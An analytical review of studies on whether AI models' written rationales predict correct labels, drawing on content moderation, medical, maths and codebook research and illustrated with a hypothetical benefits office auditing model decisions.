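Content moderators seem harder to mislead, at least with one kind of explanation. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third came with the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third came with tags on the words that named a target and the words that attacked it. People, not a language model, prepared the tags. To imitate a model's mistakes, the researchers included some posts that broke no rule and others with wrong explanations.

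The tags saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual time, and 84% of the moderators preferred them. The text of the rule saved no time. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on posts with a wrong label or a wrong explanation, so the tags neither helped moderators catch wrong labels nor led them away from right decisions.

Crowd workers had more trouble in *BiasX* (2023), where explanations described the prejudice that a post implied. On the hardest toxic posts, only 60% of the model-written explanations were accurate. Workers who saw them judged 56.4% of the posts correctly, 7.7 percentage points less than workers who saw expert-written explanations. The moderators in the Snapchat study may have resisted wrong explanations because they knew the policy by heart, or because tags only point to words in the post and contain no argument.

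A benefits office can test its own caseworkers by adding claims with deliberately wrong labels to their work and hiding the rationale on a random half of those claims. It would need far more cases than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55% in the share of wrong labels that caseworkers reject, it would need nearly 400 wrong labels with a rationale and as many without.

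## Does valid reasoning predict a correct label?

A benefits office that can't recheck every decision could accept the labels backed by valid reasoning and send the rest to a caseworker. This plan helps only if valid reasoning makes a correct label more likely. Published studies seem to disagree on whether it does, partly because some measure how often correct answers come with bad reasoning, which is a different question.

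### What the office would gain

Suppose the office makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and audits the reasoning behind each one:

| | Right label | Wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 540 | 30 | 570 |
| Invalid reasoning | 360 | 70 | 430 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy given valid reasoning is 540/570, or 94.7%. Accuracy given invalid reasoning is 360/430, or 83.7%. The difference is 11 percentage points.

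The AUROC measures how well the audit ranks correct labels above wrong ones. For a yes-or-no verdict, it is the average of the share of correct labels that pass (60%) and the share of wrong labels that fail (70%), or 65%.

If the office accepts only the 570 decisions with valid reasoning, 30 of them will be wrong, an error rate of 5.3% instead of 10%. Caseworkers must then review the other 430 decisions, of which 360 have correct labels and 70 have wrong ones. A random selection of 430 decisions would include 43 wrong labels on average, so the audit sends 27 more of them to review. Caseworkers still have to recognise that these labels are wrong, which reviewers often fail to do.

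Now suppose validity is independent of correctness, so that 60% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones have valid reasoning. The office accepts 540 right labels and 60 wrong ones, so the audit leaves the error rate at 10%. Reporting only that labels with valid reasoning were right 90% of the time would be misleading, because labels with invalid reasoning were right just as often.

The difference in accuracy and the AUROC can also diverge. If only 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong and the audit works as in the table, the difference shrinks to 1.2 points while the AUROC stays at 65%. In Yue and Qu's geometry audit, the critic approved only traces with right answers, but it approved just 6% of them, so the AUROC was only 53%.

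We can't use these figures to tell whether good reasoning predicts a correct label if the definition of good reasoning already requires one. RGDT-Bench counts a warrant as complete only if the label is right, so accuracy given a complete warrant is 100% by definition. A milder form of this problem occurs when the people judging the reasoning can see the right answer.

### Predicting errors from the words of a rationale

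The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, in which Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label teachers' remarks from mathematics lessons. The six labels included "Restating", for repeating a student's words, and "Pressing for Reasoning", for asking a student to explain. A model had to write a short rationale whenever it assigned one of these labels. Trained educators had already labelled the same remarks, so the researchers knew which of the models' 30,300 labels were right.

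They then trained simple classifiers to predict whether the label was right. The input was only the words of the rationale, without their order, and excluded the teacher's remark. The best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), reached an F1 of 0.83 on lessons not used in training. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of accepted labels that were right (80.7%), and recall is the share of right labels that the classifier accepted (85.4%).

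An F1 of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. The reported figures imply that about 54% of the labels were right, so a classifier that accepted every label would score about 0.70. Out of 1,000 such labels, the random forest would accept about 570, of which 110 are wrong, and flag about 430, of which 350 are wrong. The error rate among accepted labels would fall from 46% to 19%. The invented benefits office also reviews 430 cases, but only one in six of those is an error, compared with four in five here.

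But this gain could come from identifying the label rather than judging the reasoning. A rationale usually reveals its label, and some labels are much harder to assign correctly than others. If half of the labels were Restating and right 90% of the time, and the other half were a harder label that was right 18% of the time, overall accuracy would be 54%, the same as in the random forest's data. A classifier that accepted every Restating label and rejected all others would have an F1 of 0.87, higher than the random forest's, without having learned anything about reasoning.

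Ahtisham and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the label and the model, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.83 comes from this shortcut. Their results for single labels suggest that the shortcut matters. For "Getting Students to Relate", the label for asking students to respond to a classmate's idea, the general classifier's F1 was only 0.15, possibly because it had learned to reject nearly every case with that label. A classifier trained on that label alone reached 0.46, so the rationales did contain some further signal. The corresponding figures were 0.48 for "Pressing for Reasoning" and 0.78 for "Restating". These scores are hard to compare because F1 also depends on how often each label is right.

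Some of the words that predict whether a label is correct also reflect whether the reasoning is valid. Rationales for Restating that contained "verbatim" or "exactly" tended to accompany correct labels, while those with "clarify" or "rephrase" tended to accompany incorrect ones. In one incorrect case, the model described the teacher as "changing the words", which is a reason not to choose Restating. A human auditor would also call this reasoning invalid, because the stated facts contradict the label.

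The more general signs are harder to interpret. Ahtisham and colleagues found that rationales for wrong labels used far more hedging words such as "might" and "could", and more words such as "think" and "realize". They take hedging as a sign that the model is uncertain. But their example of a rationale for a wrong label describes the teacher clarifying "that the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Here "might" is part of the idea the class is discussing and doesn't express doubt about the label.

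That rationale also contains "because", and causal words were more common in rationales for right labels (0.18 per 100 words) than in rationales for wrong ones (0.12). In rationales of about 22 words, the typical length for right labels in one category, that is about one causal word in 25 rationales against one in 38. The difference is statistically significant, but it can't help an auditor judge a particular case. Rationales were also longer when the label was wrong for every label in the majority of cases, except Getting Students to Relate, where rationales for right labels were longer.

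A detector like this could help an office sort labels in its own system, as long as the system stays the same. If the office rewrites its instructions to demand confident language, the hedges may disappear while the errors remain. Claude's errors were harder to detect, with an F1 of 0.75 compared with more than 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3. The researchers suspect that fluent models write wrong rationales that look more like correct ones.

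### Looking for contradictions

*Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that depends more on what the rationales claim. Its benchmark, R2PE, has about 38,300 cases from eight question sets, including mathematics, physics, general knowledge and fact-checking. In each case, a model answers a question five times, and the most common answer counts as final. The task is to predict whether that final answer is wrong.

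A common method is to count how many of the five answers agree. Xu and colleagues also measured how far the five responses contradict one another. For this they used a model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their combined score is

(*A* + *S*)/2

where *A* is the level of agreement, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and *S* is the average score for consistency between pairs of responses, which also lies between −1 and 1. A low score predicts a wrong answer.

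One question asks for the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four of the five attempts answered "American", and one gave the correct answer, "Canadian". The four matching answers made "American" look reliable, but the rationales conflicted about who the actor was, and the combined score correctly predicted an error.

Adding contradictions raised the F1 for detecting wrong answers by 5.1 points on average. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of threshold, rose by only 3.0 points. For fact-checking, the task most like a benefits decision, F1 rose by 3.7 points and the area by 1.7. The models were also old. On one set of questions, contradictions alone beat the count of answers for a GPT-3 model (82.0 against 72.8) but not for GPT-4 (60.6 against 64.0).

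A contradiction is better evidence of bad reasoning than a hedge, because two rationales that contradict each other can't both be true. But comparing the five rationales doesn't show which one is false, and it fails when all five share a mistake. If a smudged date makes the model read 8 months as 18 every time, the rationales will agree. Typicality models, which flag unusual patterns of steps, have a similar limit because they too can predict errors without checking whether any step is true.

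### When a program can check every step

To test whether validity predicts correctness, researchers need tasks where they can check the two separately. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school mathematics problems. Each problem gives quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in a manatee. The generator records which quantities each one is calculated from, so a program can check whether each step of a trace uses the right inputs and does the arithmetic correctly.

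The researchers trained a small model from scratch, using only valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on longer problems. These figures follow from their counts, with 4,096 problems at each length:

| Operations | Accuracy with a valid trace | Accuracy with an invalid trace | Difference | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.5% | 41% | 59 points | 0.5% |
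| 20 | 96.0% | 32% | 64 points | 7.5% |
| 23 | 93.7% | 32% | 62 points | 31.6% |

Puduppully and colleagues emphasise the last column. On familiar problems, a right answer is good evidence of a valid trace, but on the hardest ones nearly a third of right answers come with an invalid trace. They also conclude that the correlation between validity and correctness drops on longer problems, but the difference in accuracy between answers with valid and invalid traces hardly changes. At 23 operations, if an office accepted only answers with valid traces, the error rate among accepted answers would be 6%, down from 42% overall. The office would have to review the other 58% of answers, about a third of which would be right.

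A valid trace can precede a wrong answer here because the program doesn't check whether a step adds or multiplies. With a complete check, a valid trace in mathematics should hardly ever precede a wrong answer.

Many of the invalid traces that led to right answers did so by luck. At 23 operations, 384 of them passed every check on form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. In 234 of these, the faulty step happened to produce the right value. In another 119, the model got a wrong value and later multiplied it by zero. Such luck is limited here because the answers range from 0 to 22. With only two labels, it would be far more common, and validity would separate right from wrong labels less sharply than in this table.

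Training affects whether validity predicts correctness even more than the number of answers does. Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on traces whose first part was an unreadable jumble of the right words and numbers. The model given the lightest version of this treatment was about as accurate as the one trained on clean traces, even on long problems, but none of its traces was valid, so validity could not predict which of its answers were correct. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems also never wrote a valid trace. They answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly but mostly failed on longer ones.

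### The case for independence

The strongest claim that valid reasoning does not predict a correct label comes from Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They trained small models to answer questions about short texts, such as where a man worked while he was also employed at a certain university. Each trace has two parts that a program can check, the type of question and the fact in the text that answers it. They trained one version of each model on correct traces and another on deliberately wrong ones, with correct answers in both cases.

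Training on wrong traces did surprisingly little harm. On questions about overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B was right 63.9% of the time after training on wrong traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. On questions people typed into a search engine, it did better after training on correct traces, with 26.3% right compared with 20.3% for wrong traces.

The researchers then tested whether a correct trace and a correct answer were statistically independent. They used a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in a four-cell table, like the benefits office's, with the counts expected if the two were independent. They got 0.34 for one model and 2.93 for the other, both below the 3.84 threshold for significance, and wrote that "the null hypothesis is correct".

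This doesn't follow. Failing to find a relationship doesn't prove that there is none, and 2.93 is not far from the threshold. More importantly, they ran the test only on the models trained on wrong traces. That training had taught the models to follow a wrong trace with a right answer, so one would expect a weak relationship. The result is weak evidence about models without that training.

Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. We can't tell from this figure either whether a correct trace makes a correct answer more likely, unless we also know how often the answer was right after an incorrect trace. The study does show that a model can learn to answer well while writing wrong reasons.

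Kambhampati and colleagues summarise similar findings from their work on mazes. They trained models on the records of a standard search algorithm, so that a program could check whether a model's trace was a valid search. Valid traces were only loosely correlated with correct paths, especially on mazes unlike those in the training data. Further training that rewarded correct paths improved accuracy but didn't necessarily make the traces more valid. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people should decide how far to trust an answer by checking the answer itself, not by reading the trace.

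That is good advice where the answer can be checked, as with a path through a maze. But a benefits office wants to read the reasons because it rarely has an independent way to check the label. The evidence that valid reasoning and correct labels are independent is also less varied than it looks, since Kambhampati co-authored the mathematics, question-answering and maze studies.

These results do not transfer easily to the models that organisations use. The mathematics model has 124 million parameters, and the question-answering models have between one and eight billion. All of them were trained to write in a fixed format, using traces that the researchers designed. Large commercial models write freely and were trained on a vast range of sound arguments, which could strengthen the link between their reasoning and their answers. But developers also reward many of them for correct answers alone,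 which could weaken it.

A study of physics solutions by Yeadon and colleagues offers some evidence from leading models. All the sound solutions had the right answer, compared with only 22% of those with an error. But in physics, unlike in benefit claims or diagnoses, a wrong answer always implies an error in the solution.

### Clinicians' ratings and predictive accuracy

In medicine, people have to judge the reasoning, and their ratings don't reliably rise with accuracy across tasks. *ClinicRealm* had clinicians rate models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on predictions about hospital patients. On the task of classifying whether patients had died or survived, using their discharge summaries, the best AUROC was 97.9% and the clinicians rated the reasoning 4.30 for accuracy and safety. High scores are easier to get on this task because the summaries were written after the outcome, although the researchers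 removed explicit mentions of it.

In predicting readmission within 30 days, the best model reached an AUROC of 87.6% from discharge summaries, but clinicians rated its reasoning only 2.80 for accuracy and safety. GPT-5 reached 65.7% from tables of measurements and test results, but the clinicians gave the best model's reasoning on that version 3.60. They also rated that reasoning higher for clarity and usefulness, at 4.05 compared with 3.13. An office that chose between the two systems by the quality of their reasoning would probably pick the worse predictor. However, the ratings cover only 25 cases per task, and agreement between clinicians ranged from fair to substantial.

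*Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between two models on the same epilepsy task. Models were given 1,269 descriptions of seizures, such as a sudden flinging movement of the right arm, and had to estimate in which of seven brain regions the seizure began. The right answer came from patients whose seizures had stopped after surgeons removed that region.

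Without special prompting, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 52.3% and the open-weight model Mixtral 51.7%. A clinician who didn't know which model had written what then rated the reasoning in 81 responses from each:

| | GPT-4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for the brain region | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| Reasoning rated correct | 56.8% | 29.6% |
| Reasoning rated complete | 65.0% | 34.6% |
| Contains an error of medical knowledge | 17.3% | 43.2% |
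| Citations accurate | 76% | 19% |

GPT-4's reasoning was correct almost twice as often as the other model's, but it located seizures hardly any better. The descriptions may contain too little information for good reasoning to help much. Two epilepsy specialists scored 48.8% and 46.8% on a sample of the descriptions, and always naming the most common region would score 38.2%. Both models date from 2023, and a single clinician did the rating, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap.

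The office wants to know whether bad reasoning can identify the wrong decisions within one system, and comparisons between tasks or models don't show this. Dani and colleagues don't report how often each model's correct reasoning came with the right region. ClinicRealm comes closer to an answer because its clinicians also marked specific errors in 100 cases. The models were wrong in 61 of these cases, nearly always because they predicted a death or readmission that didn't happen.

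Among the 60 false alarms, clinicians found invented or incorrect facts in 17, unwarranted confidence in eight and missing information in two. Some cases may have had more than one of these faults, so at least 33 false alarms had no marked error. At most three of the 39 correct predictions had a marked error. A marked error was therefore strong evidence that a prediction was wrong, but the absence of one was only weak evidence that it was right. If a hospital had accepted only the predictions without a marked error, at least 47% of them would still have been wrong, compared with 61% of all 99. This probably overstates the improvement, because the clinicians could see the outcome.

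### Very low false-alarm rates

A check can be informative on average and still be useless to an organisation that tolerates few false alarms. The audit in the benefits example disputes 40% of correct labels, but platforms that block harmful posts often need a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. At that rate, letting a model write out its reasoning can make it a worse detector, even if it gets more labels right overall.

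Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested models that detect unsafe text, with and without written reasoning before the label. A version of Llama-3-8B trained for this task got 80.6% of labels right with reasoning and 76.9% without. But with reasoning, it flagged 15.3% of safe texts as unsafe. When the researchers raised the threshold until the model flagged only 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without. The pattern was similar for most of the models they tested, and for detecting answers that a source document doesn't support.

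The threshold applies to a score, the probability the model gives to the label "unsafe". Without reasoning, many scores lie in the middle, and they tend to be less extreme when the label is wrong. With reasoning, nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, whether the label is right or wrong.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 harmless posts and 100 harmful ones, and accepts at most ten false alarms. Without reasoning, the model scores 100 harmless posts between 0.5 and 0.8, and 40 harmful posts above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 catches those 40 with no false alarms. With reasoning, the model scores only 50 harmless posts above 0.5, so accuracy improves. But it gives all 50 a score of 0.99, the same score it gives most of the harmful posts. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging those 50 will therefore miss most of the harmful posts.

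Chegini and colleagues traced how this happens by stopping the model after each word of its reasoning and recording the probability it assigned to "unsafe". In one false alarm, a user had asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The probability started at 9% and rose to 99% as the model wrote that the topic might attract vulnerable people and that some of them might be exposed to misleading content. On average, the probability rose in the same way in other false alarms.

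The reasoning in that example is full of words such as "may" and "possible", but the score indicates near certainty. A reader, or a classifier trained on hedging words, might have noticed the weak argument, which the score did not reflect. An office that sends only low-confidence labels to its caseworkers should therefore not rely on a score taken after the reasoning. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from runs with and without reasoning kept the higher accuracy and restored much of the ability to catch unsafe text at low false-alarm rates.

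## How can reasoning follow every rule and still give the wrong label?

When written rules decide a case, a wrong label always has a cause that an auditor can name. Suppose the facts in a rationale are true and complete, the rules are right, the model's judgments are sound, and the label correctly states the conclusion. The label must then be right. So if compliant reasoning, which passes the audit's checklist, ends in a label that differs from the reference label, either one of these conditions fails or the reference label is wrong. That leaves six possible causes, and all of them can arise in the benefits office:

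| Cause | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A newcomer who is not a student has lived in the country for 8 months. The rationale gives 18, and the label is "payable". | Comparing the rationale with the file |
| Omitted fact that triggers an exception | A student's proof of enrolment never reached the file, and the label is "not payable". | Asking the claimant |
| Judgment the rule leaves open | The model counts a six-hour evening course as study, but the officials do not. | Several reviewers who decide independently |
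| Slip from conclusion to label | The rationale concludes that the student exemption applies, but the label is "not payable". | Comparing the rationale's conclusion with the label |
| Defective rule | The office's instructions leave out the student exemption. | Looking for patterns in the errors and checking the instructions against the law |
| Wrong reference label | The model rightly answers "payable", but the answer key is older than the exemption. | A second decision by someone who hasn't seen the key |

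Several causes can occur together. A stricter checklist can rule some of them out, for example by making reviewers compare dates with the file. In medicine, even the whole file may not settle the diagnosis. The missing fact is then one that nobody has yet, such as a scan result.

### False facts with apparent support

A false claim is harder to spot when the evidence seems to support it. In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer hard questions using Python or Wikipedia, then had GPT-5 read the traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 36.6% of those traces, the evidence appeared to support the wrong answer. An auditor who checks only whether a rationale cites supporting evidence would pass them.

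Looking more closely at the evidence can expose many such errors. When people examined 240 of the wrong traces, they found that the model had absorbed contradictory evidence in 34.6%, treated irrelevant evidence as support in 24.6%, taken partial evidence at face value in 15.4%, and misread correct evidence in 15.0%. They could not classify the rest. The reviewers knew that every answer was wrong, so an auditor without that knowledge would probably find fewer faults. The models' confidence would not help the auditor either, because the models still gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 80% in 98% of the traces that GPT-5 had labelled contradictory or irrelevant.

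Sometimes the file itself contains a false fact. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which researchers put invented details, such as a laboratory value, into medical prompts. Models accepted the details and reasoned from them in 50% to 82% of cases. If a claimant's form wrongly gives 18 months of residence, a rationale that repeats that figure will match the file. The office can catch this error only by comparing the form with a separate record, such as the date of entry at the border.

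### Omitted facts

A model's reasoning can also leave out a fact in its input. Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, describe a Swiss practice question about a pregnant woman who is Rh-negative. Her blood contains antibodies that can harm an Rh-positive fetus, and a child from her first marriage needed treatment for this. GPT-4o recommended an ultrasound scan to look for anaemia in the fetus and dismissed testing the father's blood because the woman already had the antibodies. But the words "first marriage" suggest that this baby has a different father. If he is also Rh-negative, the antibodies pose no danger to the fetus. An auditor who checked only the facts that GPT-4o mentioned could easily miss this.

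In emergency triage, models seem to give too much weight to the complaint that brought the patient in. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on conversations between nurses and patients. The models had to assign one of five levels of urgency, and could wait for more of the conversation before deciding. The score was a weighted kappa, which penalizes larger mistakes more. On 50 conversations, three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, so the conversations contained enough information, but the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians also tended to wait longer than the models before deciding.

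Deleting the first four turns, which contained the main complaint, changed the models' scores at every later stage, but deleting later turns made almost no difference. Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, which usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first. However, when they moved the complaint to the end, the scores returned to normal once the models had read it. The models therefore seem to have relied more on the complaint's content than on its position, although shuffling all the turns did change their scores.

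The researchers also argue that models detect the later evidence but fail to use it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could list warning signs from the later turns, and they found more in urgent cases. In four other models, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. These results support the argument only indirectly, because the two tests used different models. The study scored labels, not rationales, but a rationale from such a model could apply the triage rules correctly to the complaint and never mention the warning sign that should have changed the result.

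The hardest omissions to catch involve facts that nobody asked for. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a woman who tells a triage system that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it reached its peak within seconds while she was lifting a suitcase, which suggests bleeding around the brain. The system doesn't ask about this, and it assigns her to routine follow-up. They also cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the researchers cut the patient's history to a fifth of its full detail, the share of cases in which models recognised that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

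An auditor cannot discover such a fact by reading the file, but a checklist can show that the information is missing. An auditor can't tell from the rationale "there is no evidence that she is a student" whether anyone asked her. The benefits office could require every refusal to include the claimant's answer to a question about whether they are studying.

### Slips between the conclusion and the label

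In another of the Swiss questions, a boy has cut his finger and can't bend either of its two outer joints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained that a different tendon bends each joint and that both tendons must therefore be impaired. It then chose the option in which only one tendon is severed.

Strasser and colleagues put this error in a wider category, in which the stated facts are right but the conclusion is wrong. With English instructions, the category covered nine of Claude's 13 wrong answers and five of GPT-4o's 12. An audit that checked only the facts would pass all 14. These counts are too small for a reliable rate, and not every error in the category is a slip like the one about the finger.

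Slips also occur when the answer is not a choice between options. Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks*, asked GPT-4o to translate a genetic sequence into a protein. It explained the procedure correctly and identified the right amino acids in the right order, but its final answer had an extra letter near the start and a scrambled ending. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) reports 31 errors by Claude Sonnet 4 on logic problems with unfamiliar names for the operators. In all 31, every step was correct but the declared answer was wrong.

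A tool's correct output doesn't prevent this kind of error. In an example from the study of Python and Wikipedia, a model had to find the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Python correctly returned 98,770 and confirmed that choosing 3 items from 85 gives the same number. The correct option included both expressions. The model had favoured it before using Python, but then switched to the option with only the number because a single value seemed more direct.

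*Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reasons and answers diverge in about 65,000 traces from six models on history and politics questions in six languages. A judge model read each trace without its final answer and inferred the answer from the remaining text. A trace counted as inconsistent if the judge inferred a different answer or could not infer one. Depending on the model, 0.9% to 3.1% of traces were inconsistent in English and 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean. Among traces with wrong answers, the rates were 3.4% to 12.9% in English and 18.0% to 28.1% in Korean.

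Most wrong answers came with reasoning that supported them, so slips seem to cause only a minority of errors. The difference between languages is less certain. The researchers translated every non-English trace before the judge read it, and a bad translation can make a sound trace look inconsistent. The judge also agreed with the human reviewers in only 62.5% of 24 cases.

A benefits office that automatically compares rationales with labels will catch clear slips. A mismatch may also mean that the label did not come from the written reasons, and checking for that requires a different kind of test. Either way, the office should not simply change the label to fit the rationale, because the rationale may be wrong.

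### Judgments the rules leave open

Sometimes a model and the officials agree on every fact and rule but apply a vague term differently. One Swiss question concerns a two-year-old who has had a short seizure and seems to have a fever. Claude sent him straight to an emergency centre, but the answer in the key was for his parents to take him to their doctor the same day. The reviewers noted that same-day appointments are available in Switzerland but not everywhere, and that even Swiss exam candidates might reasonably disagree.

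Such disagreements are common in content moderation. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision, so in some of them moderators may have been correcting a program's mistakes.

Careful comparison doesn't always reveal which decision is better. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied the policy of the social network Bluesky to the same posts. For example, one model called a post intolerant because it targeted Christians, and the other called it rude because of its crude language. For each disagreement, two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better and which the policy supported more. They agreed only slightly more often than chance on both questions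 (kappa of 0.27 and 0.25). They judged only posts that had divided the models, so agreement on ordinary posts is probably higher.

Some of this openness disappears when reviewers can see the full rules. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) had an audit model review 37,286 moderation decisions from r/AskReddit three times, with more detail about the rules each time. With only the rules' titles, it judged that the rules could also support the opposite decision in 18.2% of cases. This fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full text, including examples and exceptions. If officials disagree about evening students, their office should therefore first check whether a more detailed guideline already covers the case.

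An answer key needs a third option besides "payable" and "not payable" for the cases that remain open. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test for moderation models, includes a task in which the model classifies each case as "decidable" or "underdetermined". A confident label in an underdetermined case is then an error, whichever label the model chose.

### Defective rules

If the instructions are wrong, a model can give the same wrong label in hundreds of cases, each with a rationale that follows them. An auditor who checks the cases one at a time against those instructions will approve every case.

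Researchers who classify texts call such instructions a codebook. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, developed an audit for finding defects in a codebook before a model labels a large collection. It has five steps:

1. Have the model label a sample of documents that already have reference labels, and calculate precision, recall and F1 for each category. Select a category if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if it has the largest gap between precision and recall and that gap is unlikely to be chance.
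2. Find out which categories the model confuses with the selected ones.
3. Read five to ten affected documents for each major pattern and attribute the errors to a source.
4. Revise the codebook only where the same clause causes trouble in most of the documents reviewed, changing one entry at a time.
5. Test the original and revised codebooks on other documents that played no part in the diagnosis.

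The third step distinguishes four sources of disagreement between the model's label and the reference label. If the codebook clearly supports the reference label, the model made an error. If it clearly supports the model's label, or if similar documents have different reference labels, the problem is in the reference labels. If the codebook is ambiguous or contradicts itself and a clarification would fix it, the codebook is defective, as when the instructions leave out the student exemption. If resolving the disagreement requires a rule that nobody has decided on yet, such as whether evening courses count, the issue is a substantive open judgment that experts must settle.

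Tai and Li first applied the audit to a codebook with twelve categories of political violence in Pakistan, using Llama 3.3. The model performed worst on the category "Other", labelling 30% of the documents that belonged there as assassinations. The codebook defined an assassination as a deliberate attack on a particular person, but a clarification extended the label to cases where "a body is found with bullet wounds". A model that followed the clarification would label any unexplained killing an assassination, and could cite the codebook to justify it.

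The researchers added the condition that the report must indicate deliberate targeting, and they defined "Other" more precisely. On 1,045 new documents, the F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The F1 for riots also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although nobody had edited that entry. The average F1 over all twelve categories hardly changed (0.731 to 0.734), partly because the model now found only 26% of government attacks on civilians, down from 33%. The researchers had not edited that entry because the reference labels were inconsistent. Coders had put near-identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses into different categories.

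The second codebook was for classifying politicians' statements about European summits. One clarification put statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do under "Descriptive", while other guidance allowed such statements to count as claiming or sharing credit. After the researchers resolved the conflict, the F1 for sharing credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65 on 321 new statements, and the average over the four categories rose from 0.65 to 0.68.

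The original coders of these statements reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably developed conventions it never wrote down. A benefits office runs the same risk if its experienced officials all know an exception that is missing from the model's instructions.

Whether a clause counts as defective depends partly on the model. The revisions to the political violence codebook also helped a second model, Gemma 4, but the revision for the summit statements did not reproduce its gains on Gemma. A different revision, written for Gemma, improved its F1 for sharing credit by 0.04 and lowered Llama's by 0.03. Tai and Li caution that a higher F1 shows only that the new wording reproduces the reference labels better, which doesn't make the wording right. As a stronger test, they suggest having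 people apply both versions.

An office that wants to copy the last step needs a test sample large enough to show an effect. The researchers roughly calculate that the sample should contain at least eight cases with the diagnosed error. If the error affects 2% of student claims, the office needs about 400 student claims.

Some gaps in the rules become visible only when a model labels a whole collection. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, had GPT-4o look for six themes in 3,149 emails about software projects. It did well in testing, with an F1 of 0.74 to 1.00. But when one of the researchers checked 60 positive labels for each theme from the full collection, 8% to 54% were wrong.

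The errors fell into two classes. In a misinterpretation, the model broke the written definition, for instance by counting any mention of a mentor when the definition required an assessment of the mentoring. In "meta-discussion", the email debated a criterion without applying it to the project. A claimant's file could cause a similar error if it contained a letter asking whether evening students qualify, which is not evidence that she is one. A misinterpretation breaks the rules, so a good audit of the rationale should catch it. The boundary between debating a criterion and applying it became clear only in use, and the researchers had to describe it before a reviewer could check for it.

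They then had GPT-4o reread each positive label with its rationale and reject the label if none of the stated reasons held up. This raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.25, depending on the theme. Judge models did much worse at finding defective reasoning in RGDT-Bench and VAIR, but the answers in those tests were correct. Here the labels to be rejected were wrong, and the instructions described the errors to look for.

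### Wrong reference labels

When a model's answer differs from the reference label, the label may be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-checking system in which a program converted reviewers' comments into reference labels. Whenever a certain piece of text was missing, the program labeled the contract compliant, even if the reviewer had described a violation. A model correctly reported that one contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge model marked this as a false alarm because the reference label was wrong.

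Such errors can affect a large part of a test. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, examined MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculations. Its developers had GPT-4 extract the patient data, and scripts then calculated the scores. The researchers found three kinds of error:

- GPT-4 misread a fact, for example by apparently confusing haemoglobin with albumin.
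- The script applied a faulty rule, such as counting one part of a coma score twice.
- The question had no answer, as when it asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient with low blood sugar.

To estimate how common these errors were, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers five times without seeing the original. They generally kept an answer if at least four runs agreed. For at least 27% of the test, the new answer contradicted the original or indicated that the question had no answer. Physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the new answer in 37 and the original in 10. This sample is weak evidence about undisputed cases, but it suggests that most of the large disagreements came from errors in the original key. Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original key than against the corrected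 one.

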